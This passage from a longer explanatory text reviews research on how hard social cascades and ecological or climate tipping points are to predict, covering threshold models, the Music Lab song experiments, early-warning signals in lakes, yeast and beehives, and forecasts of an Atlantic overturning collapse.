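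Granovetter also reports David Dozier's test of the threshold model on records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics relate to her threshold, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were close to perfect. This is encouraging, but it wasn't a true forecast, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women decided.

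The extreme sensitivity depends partly on assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to the make-up of the group, and so more predictable. In Granovetter's second crowd, for example, if each of the 99 bystanders has a 1 per cent chance of joining on impulse, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does so in the first round, which is enough to set off everyone else. Given a few rounds, both crowds would almost certainly riot.

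### Revolutions that surprise the people in them

People living under a dictatorship have a reason to hide what they want. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls hiding it preference falsification and uses the idea to explain why nobody anticipated certain major revolutions. People who come to dislike their government tend to conceal it as long as the opposition looks weak. But they also do not like to misrepresent themselves, as Kuran said in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Each person has a threshold, the size of opposition at which the danger of speaking out falls below the discomfort of keeping quiet.

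Granovetter's second crowd can represent such a country. Only one citizen in a hundred openly opposes the government, and the government looks secure. The others may grow more discontented for years, and their thresholds may fall a long way, without any of them openly dissenting. Then something trivial lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1, and the whole population joins the opposition. Each citizen knew only their own threshold, so the participants would be as surprised as everyone else.

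The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe fit this description. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, the Allensbach Institute, a German pollster, asked East Germans whether they had expected, a year earlier, a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. People usually exaggerate in hindsight how much they foresaw, so the true share was probably higher.

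Surprise alone is weak evidence for Kuran's theory, however, because the members of Granovetter's crowd would be surprised too, and none of them hides anything. Kuran's theory differs in claiming that many people privately opposed the government beforehand. Interviews after a revolution can't settle this, because by then the old government's supporters have reason to keep quiet. A fair test would need confidential surveys taken in advance, including under governments that survived. If hidden opposition were just as common under those governments, it would show that a government is vulnerable but would be little help in predicting when it will fall.

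### When a cascade can cross a network

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied people who see only a few neighbours in a network and join once a certain fraction of those neighbours have joined. Someone with a threshold of 18 per cent will follow a single neighbour if they have four neighbours, since one is 25 per cent of them, but not if they have ten, since one is only 10 per cent. Watts calls people "vulnerable" if one neighbour can tip them, and a cascade that starts from one person has to spread through vulnerable people at first.

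Let p(k) be the share of people with k neighbours, z the average number of neighbours, and v(k) the chance that someone with k neighbours is vulnerable. A small start can set off a very large cascade if

(1/z) × Σ k(k − 1) v(k) p(k) > 1

A link from someone who has just joined has probability k p(k)/z of leading to a person with k neighbours, because well-connected people are at the end of more links. That person joins with probability v(k) and can then pass the behaviour on along k − 1 other links. The left side is therefore the average number of new links that each link activates. If it is above 1, the cascade can keep growing, as in an epidemic where each patient infects more than one other person.

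If everyone has a threshold of 18 per cent and the links are random, the left side is 0.5 when people average half a neighbour each, 1.9 with three, 1.1 with 5.5 and 0.3 with eight. Very sparse networks are safe because they have too few links for anything to spread, and dense ones are safe because one neighbour is too small a fraction of a person's neighbours to tip them.

Large cascades are hardest to foresee in networks just below the upper limit. Almost every disturbance there dies out at once among people with many neighbours. On rare occasions, one reaches the connected group of vulnerable people. Once they have all joined, others have several active neighbours and join as well. In Watts's simulations close to this limit, one start in 1,000 set off a cascade, which spread to essentially the whole network. Nothing distinguishes such a start beforehand from the harmless ones. A record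 of survived shocks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each shock has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a cascade, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 shocks in a row cause none. Defaults can spread between banks in a similar way.

It is less clear how well the model describes real cascades. Watts noted that there was too little data on cascade sizes to tell which systems behave this way. Economists also have a rival to threshold models, in which people treat others' choices as evidence about which option is better, and so copy them. According to *Craft, Curiosity, and Knowledge* (Watts and Brandt, 2026), an interview about Watts's career, the two models rest on incompatible assumptions and make different predictions, so at least one must be wrong. Both had been cited thousands of times when Watts compared them about 25 years ago, but nobody had run an experiment to decide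 between them.

### The same songs in eight worlds

It is hard to show that a hit song could easily have been a flop, because history happens only once and the song may simply have been what people wanted. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same small music market several times in parallel.

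Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free. In each of two experiments, a fifth of the participants saw only the names of bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads and had about 700 participants. The website showed the songs in a randomly ordered grid in the first experiment and in a list ordered by popularity in the second.

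*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the detailed numbers. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequally downloads are divided among songs, from 0 when all songs have the same number to nearly 1 when one song has them all.

| | Random grid | List ordered by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
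| Gini coefficient without download counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Social influence made hits bigger in all sixteen worlds, and stronger influence had a stronger effect. It also made hits harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. In both experiments, this difference was larger than that between two random halves of the group that saw no counts. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment than in the first, though this increase could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

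A song's quality still affected its success. Salganik and Watts measured quality by market share among people who saw no download counts, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. They then tested how well market share could be predicted, adding up the errors over all 48 songs. In the second experiment, guessing that every song would get an equal share gave a total error of 0.77. Using each song's popularity without social influence as the prediction gave an error of 0.65, only 16 per cent less.

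Some of that remaining error is sampling noise, because a typical song had only about 20 downloads in each world. But if each download were an independent draw, noise would produce a total error of at most about 0.2. Most of the 0.65 must have another source, and the download counts are the obvious candidate.

When they repeated the second experiment on a smaller scale, with 2,930 older and more international participants, inequality and unpredictability again rose with social influence. But unpredictability was lower than before, and knowing the songs' independent popularity now cut the error by 38 per cent. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because the new participants listened to twice as many songs, so good ones were less likely to go unnoticed. A song's success with one group was almost no guide to its success with the other. Predicting the younger group's results from the older group's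 was 2 per cent better than guessing that all songs would have equal shares, while predicting the older group's results from the younger group's was 3 per cent worse.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes an experiment with 12,207 participants in which researchers inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, which again suggests that influence can override moderate differences in quality more easily than large ones.

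Salganik and colleagues ran these experiments in a market with 48 songs and no radio, advertising or critics. They expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which is plausible, but the experiments don't measure how much stronger.

### How well forecasts have done

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually score such forecasts by R², the share of the variance in outcomes that a model explains. A model with an R² of 0 does no better than predicting the average for every case, and an R² of 1 means perfect prediction. R² makes weak models look somewhat better than they are, since at an R² of 0.5 the typical error is still 71 per cent of the error from always predicting the average.

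Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many people would share a Twitter post, using only information available before it appeared. They had an exceptional amount of this information, including how well the same content had done before, but their best model explained less than half the variance. An earlier model of the same kind had explained about 34%, and most of its predictive power came from the poster's past success.

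Claims of much greater success often concern an easier task, which is predicting how a cascade will continue once it has begun. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), for example, examines forecasts of whether a cascade that has reached a certain size will double. Such forecasts are useful to an advertiser who can still change a campaign. But they rely largely on the tendency of popular things to become more popular, and they can't be used to identify in advance which post will take off.

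Life outcomes have proved harder to predict than posts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children in the Fragile Families study, which had followed American families since the children's birth. The outcomes, measured at age 15, included school grades, material hardship and eviction. The organisers scored every team on data they had withheld, so nobody could fit a model to the answers. No model reached an R² of 0.25, according to *How 457 data scientists failed to predict life outcomes* (2020), and the best scores were around 0.2. Many teams used machine learning on a rich dataset, but the winners were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

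### Chance or missing data

A low R² can have two quite different causes. The outcome may depend on chance events that nobody could know beforehand, or the forecasters may lack data or a good enough model. Martin and colleagues separate the two by writing success as

success = f(q) + luck

where q stands for everything stable about the person or product that bears on success. A forecaster who knew q and f exactly would reach an R² equal to 1 minus luck's share of the variance. Real forecasters know less, so the R² they achieve is a lower bound on what is possible. The 0.2 for children's lives can't by itself show that the rest is chance.

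Martin and colleagues see a sign of chance in the earlier Twitter model, because its forecasts were almost exactly right on average but often far off for single posts. However, base-rate forecasts of rain are also right on average, and better data can improve on them. The Fragile Families results are similarly ambiguous. The teams' errors depended much more on which family they were predicting than on the method they used. The families that were hardest to predict may have had unusual luck, or the teams may all have lacked the same facts about them, since they worked from the same data.

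Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. Suppose the same songs, with the same q, compete in two worlds with independent luck. The results share only f(q), so the correlation between the two worlds equals the highest R² that any advance forecast could achieve. Researchers can therefore measure this ceiling without building a forecasting model. If the correlation were 0.6 and the best model had an R² of 0.34, better data and models could add at most 0.26, and no advance forecast could explain the remaining 0.4.

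Music Lab is an experiment of this kind, and Salganik and colleagues conclude that no amount of knowledge about the songs or participants would remove the differences between worlds. This is slightly too strong, because each world had different, though similar, participants, who arrived in a different order. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and time of arrival might have predicted more. Nobody could know these in advance, so it is reasonable to count their effect as luck, but how much of an outcome is luck always depends on what we assume a forecaster could know. A social network could run the same test by showing one post to several separate groups of randomly chosen users.

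The distinction may matter less in practice, because even very good information may not be enough for prediction, as with the weather. Martin and colleagues also simulated products spreading through an artificial network, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. Predictions could then be much more accurate than those of any real model, but even a small error in the estimated quality of a product considerably reduced the best accuracy possible.

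Researchers can't rerun a childhood, so they can only keep adding families and better questions and see whether accuracy levels off, as the forecast horizon did in weather models. A plateau would show that more data of the same kind would add little accuracy, although another kind might still help. Ecologists are better placed because they can push one lake towards a tipping point and leave a similar lake alone.

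## Early-warning experiments in lakes and beehives

Ecologists used two small neighbouring lakes in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan to test whether warning signals appear before a whole ecosystem changes (Seekell, 2023). Small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, while Paul Lake was dominated by largemouth bass, which eat small fish. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added bass to Peter Lake in steps to tip it into a food web like Paul Lake's (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). They left Paul Lake alone as a reference, since unusual weather would disturb the plankton in both lakes.

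A few bass can start such a change because of a positive feedback. Adult bass eat the fish that compete with young bass, so more adults allow more young to survive and become adults. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe this feedback as a likely cause of a fold bifurcation in such lakes.

Peter Lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 in July 2009. The bass bred in 2009, and by late August the lake held about 1,300 young bass. As these grew, they began to eat the small fish, whose numbers declined. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton (the tiny animals that graze on algae) and algae.

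The team monitored fish and plankton through all three summers, but looked for signals mainly in chlorophyll, the green pigment of algae, because floating sensors could measure it every five minutes. Each day they computed most indicators from the previous 28 daily values. In Peter Lake, variance was high for most of the 2009 season and in early 2010. The recovery rate was close to zero and the lag-1 autocorrelation close to 1 for most of July 2009 and again in the first part of the 2010 season. A shift from fast to slow fluctuations, which theory also predicts, had appeared by late 2008.

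The slow recovery of July 2009 came about 13 months before the two food webs became similar. But this lead time is measured to the end of the transition. By early July 2009 the team had already added 27 bass, and the first large generation of young bass appeared that summer. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they saw the warnings while a transition was under way. Nobody knew where the tipping point was, so the experiment can't show that the warnings came before the lake passed it.

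Paul Lake was also an imperfect control, because it was already in the state Peter Lake was heading towards, and its algae might have been steadier for that reason. This probably doesn't explain the difference, since chlorophyll had varied slightly less in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake during the three years before the experiment. But the experiment manipulated only one lake, under what Carpenter and colleagues call ideal conditions, with slow pressure, frequent measurements and a reference lake next door.

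### A tipping point mapped in yeast

In a laboratory, researchers can find the tipping point first and then look for the signals. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) did this with baker's yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. Yeast cells digest sucrose outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar that its neighbours have broken down, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a denser one. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each culture to fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750 they moved one cell in 750, so the population had to double about nine and a half times a day to keep its size. Cultures that started dense survived, while those that started sparse died out.

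The researchers repeated the experiment at eight dilution factors and located both the stable population size and the unstable one below it. The two sizes moved closer together as dilution increased. Cultures could still survive at a factor of 1,600, but they always collapsed beyond the fold.

The team then followed at least 46 cultures at each dilution factor for five days. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation of population density more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week. By the formula φ = exp(−kΔt), this means the correlation between one day and the next rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Skewness did not change systematically.

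The experiment by Dai and colleagues is strong evidence that critical slowing down occurs before a real fold in a living system, but weaker evidence that anyone could use it in the field. They compared dozens of cultures held at different fixed conditions, whereas a lake manager has one lake and has to estimate its variance from its own past.

### Stopping when the alarm sounds

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes a test of this led by Michael Pace, who had worked on the bass experiment. His team gradually added nutrients to a lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae. A second lake received no extra nutrients, and a third received them continuously. The team stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its indicators exceeded limits set in advance.

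According to the University of Virginia, the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. Algae in the first lake quickly declined to levels similar to those in the unenriched lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake that still received nutrients.

Because the team fixed the rule beforehand, this experiment was closer to a real forecast than the bass experiment. But stopping the nutrients would probably have ended the growth of algae even without an alarm, so the recovery is better evidence that the remedy works than that the warning does. The quick recovery also suggests that this bloom, unlike the collapse in the grazing model, had little hysteresis.

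Other bloom experiments have given mixed results. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* reports that the standard deviation of most measured variables rose before a bloom, but autocorrelation and differences between parts of the lake gave little or no warning. However, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, had found such spatial signals before a bloom. Stronger shocks can also raise the standard deviation, so it may be useful for detecting blooms without being evidence of a fold.

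*Using the Theory of Alternate States in Ecosystems* describes a trial in three Ohio lakes in the summer of 2023. One lake had two blooms, and alarms sounded before each peaked when the researchers used the calmest lake as the baseline. But a warning that comes before the peak can still come after the bloom has begun.

### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

In the experiments, researchers knew what was pushing each system towards change. When they study a historical record, they usually know only that the system collapsed, and this can mislead them just as statistics once misled a court.

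In *People v. Collins* (1968), a mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a victim's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, but the California Supreme Court reversed the decision because several innocent people might match in a city of millions. The prosecutor's fallacy is the error of treating a small chance that an innocent person would match as a small chance that a matching person is innocent. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that research on past collapses is open to a similar mistake.

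Suppose conditions are stable in 1,000 lakes, each with a 1 per cent chance of tipping through a run of bad luck, while rising nutrients push ten other lakes over a fold. About 20 lakes will collapse. If a researcher collects records of these collapses, about half will be due to chance, even though any given stable lake was very unlikely to collapse.

Boettiger and Hastings tested whether chance collapses leave different records from true folds. They simulated a population that dies out if it becomes too sparse, keeping all conditions constant so that no fold was approaching. They then selected 266 runs in which the population happened to collapse, took the data up to just before the collapse, and used Kendall's τ to measure trends in variance and autocorrelation. Rising trends were more common in these runs than in the full set of simulations, although the same rules had produced both.

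A population that strays from its stable size is usually pulled back, so one that reaches the threshold by chance normally gets there through a quick series of steps in the same direction, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. When the alarm sounded, each of these populations was still more likely to return to its stable size than to collapse, so their later collapse does not show that the alarm was right.

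Boettiger and Hastings also fitted each of the 266 records with a model of a gradual approach to a fold, and the method produced no false detections. They warn that model fitting is still not immune to the fallacy. Experiments avoid it because researchers follow every replicate, including those that survive.

Even without this bias, the usual indicators make many errors. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings took three data sets and fitted two models to each, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold. They then simulated 500 series from each model and checked how well an indicator distinguished the two groups.

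| Data set | Number of points | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms: rising variance | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms: fitted model | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: rising variance | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation record from Antarctic ice | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

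For the water fleas and the ice record, variance did about as well as random alarms, which would catch 5 per cent of crashes at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Fitting a model helped in most cases. Its perfect score for the ice record shows only that the two fitted models are easy to tell apart, not that the real glaciation began with a fold.

### Nine lakes under ordinary monitoring

Gsell (2016) pointed out that nobody had assessed how well the signals worked on long-term monitoring data from lakes and other waters. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) did so for nine lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. Unlike most earlier researchers, they deliberately included periods that were not followed by a transition.

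The first step was to decide which past changes were critical transitions. To qualify, a change had to show a sudden break in the amount of plankton over time, a matching break when plankton was plotted against temperature and nutrients, two separate clusters of values, and signs of hysteresis. Plant and animal plankton were tested separately in nine lakes, and only four of the 18 cases passed. No lake had both kinds of plankton pass. Many of the other cases also changed abruptly but showed no sign of the fold on which the early-warning theory is based.

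The team then tested whether they could use the indicators to distinguish series that led to a critical transition from those that did not. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent credible intervals.

| Method | Correct on monthly data | Correct on yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, expanding window | 59% (38–77) | 71% (47–87) |
| One series at a time, expanding window | 57% (37–75) | 67% (45–84) |
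| One series at a time, rolling window | not clearly different from 50% | 29% (14–51) |
| EWSNet, a neural network | about 41% | about 41% |

An expanding window, unlike a rolling one, keeps all the earlier data as new measurements arrive. Every interval in the table includes 50 per cent, the success rate of a coin toss. The success rates are also biased upwards, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the method of removing trends and seasonal patterns that gave the best results in the lakes with transitions.

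The best all-round indicator combined several plankton series into one. On yearly data, it correctly classified 70 per cent of the cases with a transition and 52 per cent of those without. In the whole collection, 44 of 286 series (15 per cent) led to a transition. At that base rate, a warning from this indicator would raise the probability of a transition only from 15 to about 21 per cent.

These results don't refute the theory of critical slowing down. Half of the records were no longer than about 17 years. In those records, the usual window of half the record would contain at most eight or nine yearly values, compared with 485 values in the simulated grazing example. O'Brien and colleagues also call their classification of transitions a best guess, because hysteresis can be seen only if conditions improve again. But a manager with similar data would face the same limits and would not know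 in advance which method of preparing the data works best.

### Ten beehives

Honeybee colonies seem a more promising case, because a sensor can record the temperature inside a hive every few minutes and earlier researchers had proposed using these readings for early warnings. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) asked whether a colony can undergo a transition with critical slowing down, whether realistic data can reveal the slowing, and whether the signal distinguishes colonies that will die from those that will live.

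The answer to the first question is yes, at least in models. The simplest model tracks the number of bees working in the hive and the number foraging outside. As the death rate of foragers rises, the colony's stable size shrinks to zero. At that point the stable state meets the extinction state and the two exchange stability, which is called a transcritical bifurcation. Two more detailed models behave the same way.

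The simplest equation with such a bifurcation shows why this matters for a warning:

dx/dt = μx − x²

For positive μ the stable state is x = μ, and a small deviation from it shrinks at the rate μ. As μ falls, recovery slows and the stable state falls in proportion. By the time recovery is ten times slower, the population is ten times smaller, and a count would already show the decline. With the bee model's parameters, a colony settles at about 7,400 bees if 25 per cent of foragers die each day and at about 260 if 35 per cent do, just below the critical death rate of about 35.5 per cent.

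To answer the second question, Proverbio and colleagues simulated colonies with random disturbances at ten death rates between 25 and 35 per cent a day. They computed variance and autocorrelation at each rate and tested whether each measure rose as the death rate increased. With up to 10,000 simulated days at each rate, the trends became statistically significant after about 1,600 days, provided measurements were less than 100 days apart. With 365 days at each rate, they found no lasting significant signal, even with ten measurements a day. Simulating 1,600 days at each of ten death rates adds up to about 44 years, far longer than the year or two in which mites and the viruses they carry can destroy a colony.

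For the third question, they used temperatures from ten hives in northern Italy, recorded every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Beekeepers had treated five of the hives against the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor*. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones died.

They used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well each indicator separated the two groups. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen colony from the group that collapsed has a stronger warning trend than one from the group that survived. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

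| Trend in hive temperature | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in dying colonies, as theory predicts, but similar trends appeared in healthy ones. The mean was slightly better at telling the two apart, as expected near a transcritical bifurcation. But with only ten hives, random guessing would often give AUCs as far from 0.5 as those observed. The experiment is too small to rule out variance and autocorrelation as warning signs, or to show that the mean is a reliable one.

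Proverbio and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold for the mean that best separated the groups, already knowing which colonies had survived. With daily averages, the alarm sounded in all six colonies that survived and in only two of the four that died. With the 20-minute data, it sounded in all ten. The earliest of these alarms, on 24 August, did come from a colony that died, 25 days before its temperature pattern changed abruptly. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that a beekeeper might find even an unreliable warning useful if it came a month early.

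Temperature may be a poor measure of a colony's strength. Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, and in several hives the temperature stayed stable while the number of bees fell. Temperature fluctuations were also strongly correlated from the start, which can hide a further rise in autocorrelation. Counting the bees would avoid some of these problems, but it disturbs the colony and requires a trained observer to inspect the combs, so the researchers did it only about once a month.

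### Resilience instead of prediction

Supporters of the method accept much of this criticism and make a more modest claim. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating the indicators as probabilistic evidence that resilience, a system's ability to recover from disturbances, is changing, rather than as predictions of imminent collapse. On this view, a rise in autocorrelation means a lake recovers more slowly than it did last year, or than its neighbour does, even if no fold is near. The manager doesn't need to know where the threshold is, and a warning isn't wrong merely because no collapse follows.

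The yeast experiment supports this view, since cultures nearer the fold recovered more slowly. But resilience can mean either how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances or how large a disturbance it can survive, and the usual indicators, which measure the first, don't always reveal the second. When Dai and colleagues exposed cultures to a day of high salt, those at low dilution factors recovered while those at higher ones died out. The highest factor in this test was 825, but the fluctuations began to grow substantially only at around 1,000. Some cultures had therefore become too fragile to survive a large shock before the indicators gave much warning.

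The beehive results are a problem even for the modest claim that a signal too weak for prediction is still good enough for comparison. AUC only tests whether an indicator ranks dying colonies above healthy ones, which a relative measure of resilience should do even if it can't predict the date of a collapse. The poor results might be due to the small sample or the use of temperature, but they don't support the claim.

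An indicator can also rise or stay flat for reasons unrelated to resilience. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show the signals but have no critical transitions. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings describe the opposite case, a simulated food chain with chaotic dynamics in which a small increase in environmental variability wipes out the top predator. Neither variance nor skewness changes beforehand, so a manager relying on them would see no reason to act.

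O'Brien and colleagues would therefore replace the indicators with measures of stability that don't assume a fold, such as estimates of how strongly changes in one species affect the others. These could be more widely useful, but they too need good data. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account of the bass experiment, Carpenter says the warning system depends on intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. He adds that such shifts are costly and tend to be hard to reverse. That makes even weak warnings worth having where the remedy costs much less than the damage.

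## Forecasting a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

Unlike the lakes, the Atlantic has no neighbour to serve as a control. Its overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water to the far north, where the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The circulation moves a lot of heat northward across the equator, whereas the Indian and Pacific Oceans carry heat from the equator towards the poles. According to the overview *Atlantic overturning*, a shutdown would affect temperatures in Europe and North America, monsoons in India and the Sahel, sea level and hurricanes. Several research groups have found possible early-warning signals of such a collapse, and one has estimated when it will happen.

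### The salt feedback

Water sinks in the far north of the Atlantic because it is cold and salty, and therefore dense. *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6* (Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues, 2024) describes the positive feedback that could make the circulation collapse. A weaker current brings less salt north, so the surface water there becomes lighter and less of it sinks, which weakens the current further. Extra fresh water from rain, rivers or melting ice can start the process.

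The oceanographer Henry Stommel put this feedback into a simple model in 1961. A stripped-down version keeps the temperature difference between north and south fixed. Let q be the strength of the current, with q = 1 when no fresh water is added, and let s be the share of the driving density difference that freshening cancels, so that q = 1 − s. Fresh water arrives at rate f and the current flushes it away at rate qs:

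ds/dt = f − (1 − s)s

Setting this to zero gives the stable strength of the current:

q = ½(1 + √(1 − 4f))

As the freshwater input f rises to 0.24, the current's strength q declines gradually to 0.6. At f = 0.25 the current has half its original strength, but the stable state vanishes in a fold bifurcation. The recovery rate in this model is √(1 − 4f), so at f = 0.24 the current recovers from a small disturbance a fifth as fast as it did without added fresh water. After the collapse, the model settles into a weak reversed flow, which persists until f falls to zero.

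Nobody knows whether the real ocean has two stable states. Some comprehensive climate models seem to have only one. In others the current does collapse when researchers pour enough fresh water into the North Atlantic. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, produced the first such collapse in the Community Earth System Model, a widely used full climate model. (AMOC stands for Atlantic meridional overturning circulation.)

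### Signals in the surface temperature

Instruments have monitored the current continuously only since 2004, and most early-warning methods need a far longer record. Researchers therefore use a substitute measure, called a fingerprint. The most common is the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of the northern North Atlantic, minus the average for the world's oceans. This region has cooled while nearly all others have warmed, probably in part because the current now brings it less heat.

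In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2021), Boers looked for critical slowing down in temperature and salinity fingerprints of the circulation. Boers estimated the recovery rate with a method that allows for changes in how strongly the shocks are correlated, which could otherwise be mistaken for slowing. The fingerprints showed significant slowing, but simulations by an earlier generation of climate models showed no consistent sign of it. Boers concluded that the circulation may have become less stable, but this does not by itself give a date for a collapse.

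### From a trend to a date

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated a date for a collapse. They took monthly sea surface temperatures in the subpolar gyre from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted the average for each calendar month to remove the seasons. They then subtracted twice the global warming of the sea surface. Earlier researchers had subtracted it once, but high latitudes warm faster than the globe, and a factor of about two best matched a separate reconstruction of the current for 1957 to 2004.

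They assumed that this temperature index X follows a fold model with random shocks:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

Here dB stands for the shocks, σ is their strength, and A and m are constants. The condition λ is negative while the stable state exists and reaches zero at the fold. They assumed that λ was constant until some year and has since risen linearly towards zero.

In this model the recovery rate is α = 2√(A|λ|), and the variance V of small fluctuations is σ²/(2α). Combining the two gives the remaining distance to the fold:

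A|λ| = (σ²/4V)²

They computed the variance in moving windows of about 50 years, converted it into this distance and fitted a straight line. In the best fit, the approach began in 1924 and would reach the fold in 2057. Variance and autocorrelation had both risen above their earlier range in windows centred on about 1970, and stayed above it.

A second method, maximum likelihood, needed no windows. It chooses the parameter values that make the observed series most probable, and it gave a date of 2065. Estimating the date again from each of 1,000 series simulated from the fitted model, to see how far chance could shift it, gave a 95 per cent interval of 2037 to 2109. Even if the model is right, a run of random shocks could tip the current before it reaches the fold.

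The predicted date is very sensitive to the measured variance, because the distance to the tipping point depends on the square of the variance. A simplified calculation of this sensitivity compares only the variance before 1924 with that in the last 50-year window, centred on 1995, and assumes that the shocks have not changed in strength.

| Rise in variance by 1995 | Share of the distance covered | Year of tipping |
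|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | about 2040 |
| 46% | 53% | about 2058 |
| 30% | 41% | about 2098 |
| 20% | 31% | about 2156 |
| 10% | 17% | about 2333 |

A 46 per cent rise in the variance gives roughly the published date, and a 20 per cent rise gives a date a century later. Better thermometers or more ships can therefore shift the forecast a great deal, even if they distort the variance only a little.

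The published interval covers only the chance variation expected if the fold model is correct. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger because other mechanisms may be involved, and that a collapse might be only partial. When they repeated the analysis subtracting global warming once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, with an interval from 2075 to 2288.

### How the choice of data moves the date

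Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on 10,000 simulated series from a system that cannot tip, but whose average drifts and whose shocks become more correlated over time. The maximum-likelihood method gave a tipping date for every series, because it assumes that a fold is coming and estimates only when. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave a date in about three-quarters of cases.

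Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen pointed to the close fit between their model and the temperature record, but this fit is weak evidence that their predicted date is right. Ben-Yami and colleagues obtained a similarly close fit with data from a slightly more complex ocean model, yet the method predicted the tipping too early.

The temperature record is also a problem, because measurements were sparse in the nineteenth century and the compilers of each dataset fill the gaps differently. In HadISST, the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, the gap-filling keeps temperatures for poorly observed places and periods close to the average. This reduces the early variance, so part of the later rise in variance is artificial. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same maximum-likelihood method to other datasets and fingerprints.

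| Data used | Estimated year of tipping |
|---|---|
| HadISST, global warming subtracted twice | 2065 |
| HadISST, global warming subtracted once | 2123 |
| ERSSTv5, another temperature dataset, same fingerprint as in the first row | in the 3000s |
| ERSSTv5 with other fingerprints | up to beyond 4700 |
| 200 versions of HadCRUT5, reflecting its measurement uncertainty | spread over millennia; in some cases almost a quarter give "never" |

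They conclude that the data allow any date from 2050 to infinity, which is no use as a forecast.

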